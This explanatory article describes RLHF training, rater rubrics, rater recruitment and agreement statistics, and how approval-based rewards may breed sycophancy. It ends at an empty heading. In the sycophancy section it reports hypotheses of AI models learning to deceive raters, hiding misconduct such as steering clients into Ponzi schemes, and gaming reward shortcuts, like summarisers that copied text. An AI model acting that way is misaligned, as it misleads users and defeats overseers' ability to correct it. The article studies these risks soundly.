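# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how raters' scores shape what language models say

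## How human ratings became a way of training language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its output. People read the model's responses and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the first is then trained to produce responses that the second scores highly. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have all been trained this way. RLHF made language models far more usable, but it also tied their behaviour to what raters like. Critics hold that raters like agreement and confidence, and that the resulting models therefore agree with users when they should correct them and sound confident when they should admit doubt.

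### Why a model that continues text is not yet an assistant

A language model begins as a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, a pretrained model from OpenAI, in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments. When they asked what purpose a list served in a short computer program, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. Both are reasonable continuations, because one exercise often follows another on a web page.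 The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate this behavior, and GPT-3 does answer the programming question about half the time.

A language model can get better at predicting text without getting better at writing what people want, because prediction is the wrong target. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted that the usual training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym. It also rewards a model for imitating the bad writing in its data as well as the good.

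Nobody has a formula for a good answer that could be used to train a model. For summaries, researchers had long relied on ROUGE, a score based on the overlap between a summary and one that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human judges about 57% of the time on summaries from conventionally trained models, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from their own improved model. Yet people who cannot define a good summary can usually pick the better of two. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". The method relies on people recognising good answers that they cannot define, and its main weakness is that they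 may be unable to tell a good answer from one that merely looks good.

### The four steps

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT from GPT-3 using what became the standard training sequence. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. The literature calls such people labelers, annotators or evaluators; all of them are called raters here.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which raters write the responses they would want to see to a set of prompts and training adjusts the model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts, including those the raters wrote themselves. After this step, the model answers questions instead of continuing the text. However, this method requires someone who can write a good answer for the model to imitate.

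Next, the fine-tuned model produces several responses to a prompt, and a rater ranks them from best to worst. Each ranking gives a set of comparisons, which are judgements that one of two responses is better. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking four gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so once raters have read the prompt, they can supply many judgements for little extra work. Their rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

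The developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is another language model, altered to take in a prompt and a response and return a single number as a score. Training adjusts the model so that the gap between two responses' scores reflects the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. Developers use a reward model because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, whereas the model can score any number of responses that no rater has seen.

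The last step is training on the reward. The language model is now called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. It receives new prompts without human labels (31,000 of them for InstructGPT) and generates responses. The reward model scores these, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy, which is the model at the start of this step, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike the text that raters compared. Since only the reward model judges responses in this step, training pushes the policy towards whatever the raters favoured, including things they never meant to favour.

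Developers can repeat the last three steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and fitting a new reward model to them.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

The method was used to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents before it was applied to language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but may be unable to demonstrate or specify. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they showed raters pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. A simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 such choices, made in less than an hour. The team asked for comparisons because people were far more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores. The agent was trained on a reward learned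 from these choices, so people had to judge less than 1% of its interactions with its environment.

The same experiments gave an early warning that an agent can learn only part of a goal when the reward model captures only part of it. In one test, a program stood in for the human rater, and the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, so the same rally repeated without end.

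Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. When the task was to continue a passage in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model's text to the model's text from before this training 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models were "smart copiers", in the researchers' words, and lifted whole sentences from the source. Raters still preferred these summaries to ones written by people. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copying a sentence is an easy way to be accurate. Some raters also seem to have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that high marks from the same pool of raters proved only that training had fitted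 the ratings, not that the ratings captured what the researchers cared about.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by working more closely with the raters. They gave them detailed instructions, shared a chat room with them, and regularly checked their choices against the researchers' own. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the output of their smaller model to the original poster's summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from length, because the models trained on raters' choices wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the result by about five percentage points.

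InstructGPT extended the method from single tasks to almost any written request. Raters preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also tested tasks, such as summaries, in which the response should use only information from the supplied text. InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of these cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, so training for raters' approval also made the output more accurate on these tasks.

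Anthropic built its assistant the same year, with some differences in method. Bai and colleagues left out the separate stage of supervised fine-tuning, collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and updated the reward model and the policy about once a week. For helpfulness, they told raters to choose the "more helpful and honest" response but mostly let them decide what helpfulness meant. They wrote in a footnote that techniques other than pure human feedback might train honesty better, although their larger models did improve on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

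### Ratings beside other rewards

Human ratings are now one source of reward among several. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model to judge harmlessness, an early example of what is now called an AI judge. For mathematics and programming, developers can base rewards on a program's check that the final answer matches the known one or that the code passes its tests. Some rewards come from users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and partly blamed an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

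This division of labour matters for the dispute about honesty because a flattering wrong answer gets no reward when a program can check the result. Human ratings, and AI judges built to stand in for them, matter most for other tasks, such as giving advice, criticising a user's draft, explaining things and answering questions on which informed people differ. Those are also the tasks where it is hardest to tell a pleasing answer from a good one. Developers seldom publish how they weight these rewards, so a finding about a model from 2022 may not apply to one from 2026.

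### Accuracy, honesty, calibration and assertiveness

Much of the argument about RLHF goes wrong because people use one word, usually "truthful" or "honest", for several properties that can come apart.

A response is accurate if what it states about the world is true. A model is honest if it states what its own information supports and admits where that information is insufficient. Suppose a model's training data contained two conflicting but equally well-supported dates for the opening of a bridge. Stating the first date without mentioning the conflict would not be honest, even if that date was correct. The model could honestly report the conflict and lean slightly towards the second date, even if that date turned out to be wrong.

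Honesty is much harder to measure than accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues noted that testing a model's honesty would require comparing its output with its "belief" about the correct answer, and they saw no way to determine that belief. They instead measured whether the model's statements were true, but said that even this captured only a small part of what people mean by truthfulness. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) reports that researchers still lack a common definition of honesty. It distinguishes "epistemic" honesty, which means being open about the limits of one's knowledge, from "interactive" honesty, which means behaving consistently and ethically towards the user. Most research on ratings deals with epistemic honesty.

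A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives the usual example of a model that is correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Checking this takes many answers. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. One that claims 60% confidence and is right six times out of ten is well calibrated, while one that claims near certainty and is right nine times out of ten is not. The paper also warns that a model should not simply imitate what people expect from "a seemingly humble and honest expert". This matters for ratings because a rater who sees only the text has trouble telling the imitation from real calibration.

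Assertiveness, finally, is how confident a response sounds, whether or not it is accurate. A response can sound too confident or not confident enough. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved, though the pumpkin would very probably explode. The researchers suspected that this was because they had instructed raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may then have favoured responses that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. Ratings therefore don't always make a model sound more confident, and in this case they seem to have made it sound less confident because of the instructions.

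### Sycophancy and the worry about approval

In language models, sycophancy means agreeing with, deferring to or praising the user when the facts call for correction or doubt. It differs from ordinary error in its cause. A model that gives the right date until a user suggests a different one, then adopts the user's date, is sycophantic, whereas one that gives everyone the same wrong date is just mistaken. Sycophancy can therefore be tested by changing only the user's stated opinion and checking whether the answer changes.

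A model that agrees with a user is not necessarily being sycophantic, since users are often right. If a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the user replies that it is Canberra, the model should correct itself at once. Keeping its first answer would make it look independent, but it would still be wrong. A measure that counts every changed answer as sycophancy would penalise the model for accepting a valid correction.

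A language model can accept a user's false assumption for reasons other than raters' approval. When researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and credited some of them to experts. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises, which left the model little chance to learn how to handle them. Someone who saw only the response could easily have blamed the raters.

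The word "sycophant" entered discussions of AI safety with a broader and more worrying meaning in Cotra's (2021) *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only tests a child could devise. Some applicants are Saints, who want to help. Others are Sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or Schemers, who behave well until they have control and can pursue their own plans. All three may pass the tests because the child sees only their behaviour.

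Cotra argues that training cannot distinguish between lessons that earn the same scores. For example, a neural network that sees only red objects of a single shape, all under one name, may learn the colour and ignore the shape without losing any score in training. Similarly, a model that tries to be right and one that tries to win approval earn the same ratings as long as raters judge correctly. A financial adviser model that earns approval for high returns might learn to put its customers' money into Ponzi schemes, whose returns look excellent until they collapse. If raters discover this and mark it down, they could correct the model or teach it to hide better, and the two might look alike from outside.

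Cotra presented this as a hypothesis about very powerful future systems and reported the optimists' reply. Optimists expect that rewarding honest answers where people can check them will tend to produce honest answers elsewhere, because a model that simply answers honestly may be the easiest for training to find. Neither side had measurements to settle the question, and Cotra wrote that most people's arguments rested on intuitions that are hard to put into words. A later position paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, restates the pessimistic case for human-level systems. It argues that such systems, if trained by present methods, could learn to deceive to get higher reward.

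A milder form of the worry doesn't assume that models have goals or motives. A shortcut in the raters' judgement and enough training on their ratings would have been enough to make the 2019 summarisers copy text, without any plan to please anyone. This form of the worry can be tested on existing models. If it is right, raters will sometimes prefer an agreeable or confident falsehood to an unwelcome truth, and training on their ratings will make such falsehoods more common.

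## What raters are asked to judge

Whether raters prefer a pleasing falsehood depends partly on the task they receive. In a typical task, they see a user's prompt, any earlier conversation and two or more responses. They also get criteria for a good response, a scale for recording their judgement and usually a box for a written reason. The criteria and scales form the rubric. Developers writing a rubric must decide how to weigh accuracy against helpfulness and how much checking to expect of raters.

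### An invented example

Suppose a user preparing a talk writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks whether that would make a good opening. One reply corrects the claim, and another agrees with it and praises the idea. Raters score each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and its overall score is a weighted average of the three. The example and its numbers are invented.

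| Rater and reply | Helpfulness (weight 0.4) | Accuracy (0.4) | Clarity (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the fact: correcting reply | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Checks the fact: agreeing reply | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Does not check: correcting reply | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Does not check: agreeing reply | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.6 |

A rater who does not check finds both replies plausible and gives each a 4 for accuracy. If 45 of 100 raters check, the other 55 unintentionally reward flattery by preferring the false reply, even though the rubric weights accuracy as heavily as helpfulness.

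Giving accuracy more weight would not change those 55 preferences unless accuracy were the only criterion. These raters give both replies the same accuracy score, so they prefer the agreeing reply based on the other two criteria. The weight matters only for raters who check. If helpfulness keeps twice the weight of clarity, they prefer the correction when accuracy has more than about 0.29 of the total weight, and the reply they know to be false when it has less.

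The example is simpler than real rating, where a rater who discovered the error would probably lower the agreeing reply's helpfulness score as well. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a set of about 37,000 rated responses in which scores for correctness and helpfulness tended to rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.85). Raters who check would therefore favour the correction more strongly than the table suggests, but those who don't check would have the same preferences.

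### Which criterion comes first

OpenAI's published instructions for InstructGPT asked raters to judge whether a response was helpful, truthful and harmless. For most tasks, raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could choose a less truthful or harmless response only if the difference was slight, the response was much more helpful, and the task was outside high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice. A rater who knew the facts about the Great Wall would have to choose the correction, because the agreeing reply gets the key fact wrong.

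However, OpenAI wrote these instructions for its final evaluations. When collecting the ratings for training, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They explained that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first would have required hard decisions about when a model should refuse a request, and that a model might learn to refuse innocent ones. The reward model therefore learned from ratings made under the opposite priority to the published one. The training instructions favoured a false answer over a true one where the false one seemed more helpful, though an error usually makes an answer less useful.

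NVIDIA published a more detailed order of priorities with a later dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Raters look first at overall helpfulness, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Within correctness, following the user's instructions comes before factual accuracy. If a question rests on a false premise or has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the response that addresses the problem. They should mark a response "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake.

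Raters also weigh errors by their importance. NVIDIA's example is a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. A response that names Spain, the winner, but gets the date and city wrong should rank above one that gets both right but names England. Raters skip requests for high-risk advice, so the comparisons offer little guidance on how to balance truth against helpfulness when a wrong answer could do the most damage.

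Accuracy plays a smaller part in a recent OpenAI project. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media described leaked instruction guides for contractors who rate responses to real ChatGPT conversations. One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands what the user wants, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm" (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Yet according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the leak, *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the raters do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Other teams may grade it.

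The split matters because raters can spot some kinds of sycophancy without knowing the facts. Anyone can see that a reply gushes over a user's idea for a talk. But when a reply calmly and politely agrees with a user's false claim about the Great Wall, a rater has to know the claim is false to recognise the sycophancy. A project like this one could make ChatGPT sound less flattering but leave it still agreeing with users' mistakes. The leak also gives only a snapshot, as one reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

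### One overall judgement or several

Under the simplest rubric, raters choose which response is better overall. They can then consider qualities that nobody thought to list, as Anthropic's raters did in 2022 when the company let them decide what helpfulness meant. But their choice does not show why they preferred one response to the other. Wang and colleagues designed HelpSteer to address this, warning that a model trained on preferences alone might learn to favour long responses, whether or not they were helpful.

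HelpSteer's raters instead gave each response five scores from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. One training example asked for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. A response that just copied the passage's first sentence got 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. A single overall score would not have shown that the response was coherent but unhelpful.

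Separate scores help only if each one measures a single thing. HelpSteer's correctness score combined factual accuracy with completeness, so a low score could mean that a response contained a falsehood or that it left something out. The 2025 guidelines kept the combined score but let developers distinguish these cases by adding boxes for raters to tick when a response contains incorrect information, lacks key information, is out of date or refuses without good reason.

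DeepMind's researchers wrote a set of rules for Sparrow, their 2022 dialogue model, and asked raters whether responses broke them, according to the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023). Raters can answer a narrow yes-or-no question more consistently than they can score harmlessness in general, but a list of rules covers only the faults its writers foresaw. Sparrow's rules addressed correctness as well as helpfulness and harm, yet the survey mostly sets honesty aside as an aim of feedback because none of the work it reviews tackles honesty directly.

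A rating form can also collect more information than the training uses. InstructGPT's raters gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions, including whether it made up information. They then ranked the responses. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model only on the rankings. A rater could therefore report that a response made up information and still rank it first, and only the ranking would affect the reward model.

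### Scores or comparisons

Raters can score each response on its own or compare responses. Wang and colleagues chose separate scores for HelpSteer because the work grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible pairs grows with the square of that number. Raters compared responses for InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Meta's Llama 2. According to *Bridging the Gap*, people find it hard to reduce a complex response to one number, so their scores vary and may not distinguish responses of similar quality. Rankings tend to be easier to collect.

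Projects now use both scores and comparisons. Contractors on Project Lily score responses from 1 to 7, according to *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, an account of the leak in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. Under NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines, raters score responses on each criterion and then compare them on a six-step scale, from the first response being much better to the second being much better. A separate option covers cases where neither is valid.

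Raters cannot mark a tie. If they consider two responses equal, they should slightly prefer the shorter one, which counteracts any general preference for longer responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead encouraged raters to mark ties, then dropped the tied pairs when it trained the reward model.

The choice of format can decide which reply wins. In the Great Wall example, the average total across all 100 raters is 3.78 for the correcting reply and 4.06 for the agreeing one, so the false reply wins on scores as well as on votes. If the developer raises the weight of accuracy to 0.5 and keeps helpfulness at twice the weight of clarity, the vote is still 55 to 45 for the false reply, but the correcting reply has the higher average, by about 0.07 points. The raters who checked see a large difference between the replies, and average scores preserve the size of that difference, whereas a count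 of votes discards it. A comparison scale with several steps also preserves some of it. Preserving the size of differences can work against accuracy, however, if raters feel strongly about style and only mildly about facts.

### Judging as the user or as an outsider

Raters who work from stored prompts usually judge responses to someone else's question. InstructGPT's raters had to infer what the user wanted and skip tasks that were too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater's reading of a prompt might differ from what the user had meant. For borderline cases, OpenAI still asked raters to consider which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. When two responses were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters had to decide which was more likely to harm the user.

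These two questions can lead to different answers. Someone who imagines preparing the Great Wall talk may want a ready-made opening and find the correction a nuisance, while someone who considers what could go wrong will think of the audience member who knows the claim is wrong. An outsider has no pride invested in the claim, which should make agreement less tempting, but knows less about what the user needs.

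Before rating the responses, Project Lily's contractors summarize what they think the user is asking for. They sometimes also see a "user memories summary" of the user's earlier requests, which can include personal details such as where the user lives. Cox reports that this raises serious privacy concerns. The memories summary lets contractors judge how well a response suits that user, but it doesn't help them judge whether the response is true.

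### Whether raters must look facts up

In the Great Wall example, whether the false reply wins depends on how many raters check the claim. NVIDIA encouraged its raters to search the internet, for example to verify claims, but did not require it, and banned them from using language models. It also told raters to leave the links they used for fact-checking out of their written reasons, so readers of the published comparisons cannot see which claims a rater verified.

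Bans on AI tools are common in this work. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI project documents bar contractors who review other contractors' ratings from using any AI, including the writing aid Grammarly and AI translation. The bans exist because a rater who passes on a chatbot's opinion adds no human judgement. But they also take away a quick, if fallible, way to check an answer, so raters have to search and read instead, which takes time on every task.

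If a developer requires raters to check facts, the same money buys fewer ratings. Checking is wasted on a poem, but it can change which response a rater prefers when a response depends on a factual claim. The developer could require a source only for factual claims, or have separate people check the facts. With separate fact-checkers, the raters who judge overall helpfulness would need to see the findings, because otherwise they could still prefer a false response.

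### How to score "I don't know" and partial answers

A rubric can discourage honesty by giving admissions of ignorance a low score. HelpSteer's lowest correctness score, 0, covered both completely false responses and responses that did not attempt the task. If raters applied that wording literally to a factual question, "I don't know" would score no better than an invented answer. If a correct answer scored 4, a model with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly would average 1 point by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance.

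NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines changed this by reserving the lowest score for unattempted tasks where there was "no good reason" for leaving them. A model isn't penalized for declining to name the winner of a tournament if it correctly explains that its knowledge stops before the event. An outdated answer also avoids a penalty if it states the date to which it applies. For example, a response that credits Spain with three European titles loses points for missing the fourth, but one that says Spain had won three "as of July 2021" does not.

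These exceptions still rely on the rater's knowledge. Someone who doesn't know whether a question has a settled answer will struggle to tell a justified "I don't know" from an unnecessary refusal. Expressing doubt can also mislead. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters the example of a user asking why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A good response should reject the premise, since she has never been in prison. Replying that the matter is "not totally clear" would be wrong, but a rubric that rewarded every expression of uncertainty would encourage it.

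Both NVIDIA rubrics penalize a small omission less than a small fabrication. A response that leaves out a small amount but contains nothing misleading gets the second-highest correctness score, while one with minor fabrications gets the score below. A model trained on these scores would therefore score higher by omitting a detail than by fabricating one, as long as raters notice the fabrication.

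### What raters write in the comment box

Many forms ask raters to explain their choice. NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines require 10 to 50 words for each comparison and 50 to 250 words for each helpfulness score. According to *Bridging the Gap*, written comments can identify a response's faults and suggest improvements, which numbers and rankings cannot do. Simpler feedback is easier to collect and use in training.

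Developers can also use raters' comments to check whether the raters followed the instructions. Wang and colleagues searched the reasons raters gave in the 2025 comparisons for words associated with each criterion. About 49% of the reasons mentioned correctness, about the same share mentioned coherence, and 31% mentioned length. For science and mathematics prompts, 62% mentioned correctness. The search missed reasons that used less common words, so the true shares may be higher.

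NVIDIA's previous dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), came with a more direct test. The researchers had a language model classify the reasons raters gave, using a list of factors from earlier research on sycophancy. Helpfulness, correctness and similar qualities appeared in 90.1% of the reasons, style in 5.9%, and sycophantic factors, such as matching the views in the prompt, in 1.4%. The researchers took this as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance had worked.

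That is some evidence that these raters did not knowingly reward agreement, but much weaker evidence that agreement had no effect on them, because people can report only the reasons they are aware of. A rater who preferred the agreeing reply about the Great Wall without checking it would sincerely write that it was accurate, helpful and clear, and the classifier would count that comment as a judgement of substance.

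## Who the raters are and how far they agree

Whether a rater checks a claim about the Great Wall depends partly on what that person knows, how much time the job allows and whether anyone reviews the work. Most raters are contractors whom developers find through staffing companies or crowd platforms (online marketplaces for small jobs), though some developers use their own employees. To judge the quality of the ratings, developers often look at how far raters agree. This helps them find careless work, but agreement is a poor guide to whether the preferred answers are true.

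### How developers choose raters

OpenAI found its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Candidates flagged text that might upset people and ranked responses by quality, and Ouyang and colleagues compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own answers and a score of 6 for the written replies, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively. No part of the test dealt specifically with spotting false claims.

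Of the nineteen contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and about 90% had a university degree. About 90% also agreed that the pay was fair, though they were answering the people who had hired them.

For its 2022 project, Anthropic recruited US workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowd platform that pays by the task. Bai and colleagues reviewed the 20 or so most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They did not screen for agreement because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. In a survey of 115 workers from the wider pool, 82% were white, whereas just over half of OpenAI's respondents were Southeast Asian.

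Researchers who use crowd platforms may know little about their raters. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, used raters hired through Prolific. The platform marketed them as specialists in labelling data for AI, but the researchers knew only that they were in the United States or the United Kingdom.

In-house teams give developers more control. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used employees and full-time interns who labelled data during normal working hours. Their labels were not for training, but the same arrangement would let a rater look up a fact without losing pay.

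### The move towards specialists

Someone without medical training can judge whether an answer about heart disease is clear, but may not notice a dangerous mistake in it. Scale AI began with large numbers of contractors labelling text and images, and has gradually recruited better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). An unnamed source told Fortune that OpenAI had come to rely more on newer suppliers such as Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies.

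Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Applicants for this kind of work first have a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses their pace and use of filler words as well as their answers. A fluent speaker may therefore do well without being a careful reader.

Scale AI's platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for US doctors to evaluate AI responses, but up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. These figures come from Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which reports on an essay by Yale researcher Julián Posada. Outlier's terms allow it to delay payment during an investigation and to close an account immediately for any reason.

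Posada cites interviews by the journalist Josh Dzieza with more than 30 workers on such platforms. Nearly all described growing demands, less time for each task and falling pay. One designer earned $21 an hour labelling videos for Meta until the project ended. Days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, also includes complaints about time pressure and unclear evaluation standards.

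Infobae reports that Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle workers' claims over unpaid wages and expenses. The defendants deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. A lawsuit in Texas accuses Mercor of wrongly classifying doctors, lawyers and engineers as contractors, monitoring their screens and deducting hours before paying them.

Outlier workers have also complained of irregular earnings and of software that takes screenshots, according to Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*. A source told the newspaper that the software is used to ensure accurate payment, not to monitor workers continuously. Scale AI said contributors can choose when and how they work.

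### What an agreement rate measures

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters make the same judgement, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Two people who choose between two replies by tossing coins will agree about half the time, and chance agreement is even higher when one answer is much more common than the other.

Suppose two raters each check the same 100 replies for false claims, and each flags 10. They both pass 82 replies and both flag 2, so they agree on 84%, which is barely better than chance. If each had flagged 10 replies at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%, by both passing about 81 and both flagging about 1.

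Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The raters agreed on 84% of replies overall, but of the 18 replies that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only two.

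Kappa is also hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the other, because a few disagreements can then lower it sharply. The human raters in *SpecEval* had a low kappa, which the researchers attributed to most responses complying with the rules. They therefore used kappa to compare people with AI judges and gave little weight to its absolute level.

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired to check the results without taking the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening raters for agreement with the researchers evidently didn't guarantee more agreement among the raters. Ouyang and colleagues considered both rates quite high, and noted that researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project had agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If chance agreement was 50%, the training raters' rate corresponds to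 a kappa of about 0.45.

Anthropic's figure of about 63% measures how often its raters agreed with the company's researchers, so it isn't directly comparable to figures for agreement between raters. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor. Assuming 50% agreement by chance, it corresponds to a kappa of 0.26.

Specialists do not necessarily agree more. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports, with three judging each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, a kappa of 0.428 on the version for more than two raters. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from random choices. Long research reports are harder to compare than most InstructGPT responses, so the similar rates don't show that expertise makes no difference.

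Developers often can't see the disagreement between raters in their own data. For most InstructGPT comparisons, OpenAI saved money by asking only one contractor for a judgment. Going by the agreement rate, a different contractor would have answered differently in roughly a quarter of cases.

### Carelessness, difficulty and values

Raters may disagree because someone was careless, because the question is hard, or because they want different things from a response, and each cause needs a different remedy.

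To catch careless raters, developers can mix in attention checks, which are tasks with an obvious right answer, or ask the same question twice. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) repeated five questions and measured how often each rater gave the same answer. Raters who contradict themselves may be careless, or they may be unable to decide.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters' carelessness isn't random, so collecting more ratings won't average it out. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They suggest that people with no real opinion will still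 give an answer when asked for one.

That result shows that a developer's choice of which raters to keep can change what the model learns, but not that the remaining raters were right. Filtering out inconsistent raters may also remove thoughtful people who changed their minds about a hard question.

Raters need more expertise or more time to judge hard questions. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. Among the experts who compared research reports, agreement was highest on law and regulation, with a kappa of 0.503, and lowest on the arts, at 0.348. The researchers attributed this to law being easier to verify. They also concluded that the errors of a model trained on these judgements came largely from "genuinely ambiguous" pairs. The agreement figures can't establish that, because when experts split two to one, the pair may be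 ambiguous or one expert may have found a mistake that the other two missed.

Raters would still disagree about some replies even if they checked every fact. Two raters may both know that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon but differ on whether the reply should say so bluntly or gently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only about 62% of the time when they gave one overall judgement. They may have disagreed about how much each quality should count, although narrow questions may also be easier to answer than a broad one.

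The developer then has to decide whose values count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between treating raters as an extension of the designers' judgement, as a source of evidence, and as people with authority to decide. It places InstructGPT in the first group because OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. Selecting raters this way makes sense if their job is to apply the researchers' standards at scale, but much less if they are supposed to represent the public. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained the model on their own preferences as well as the raters'. They suggested that raters from a minority group might deserve more weight when a text disproportionately affects that group.

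A developer who confuses these problems will choose the wrong remedy. In the Great Wall example, 55 raters prefer the false reply and 45 prefer the correction, and the two groups differ only in whether they looked up the claim. A developer who sees only the votes could mistake this for a difference in taste and try to respect both sides.

### When raters agree on the wrong answer

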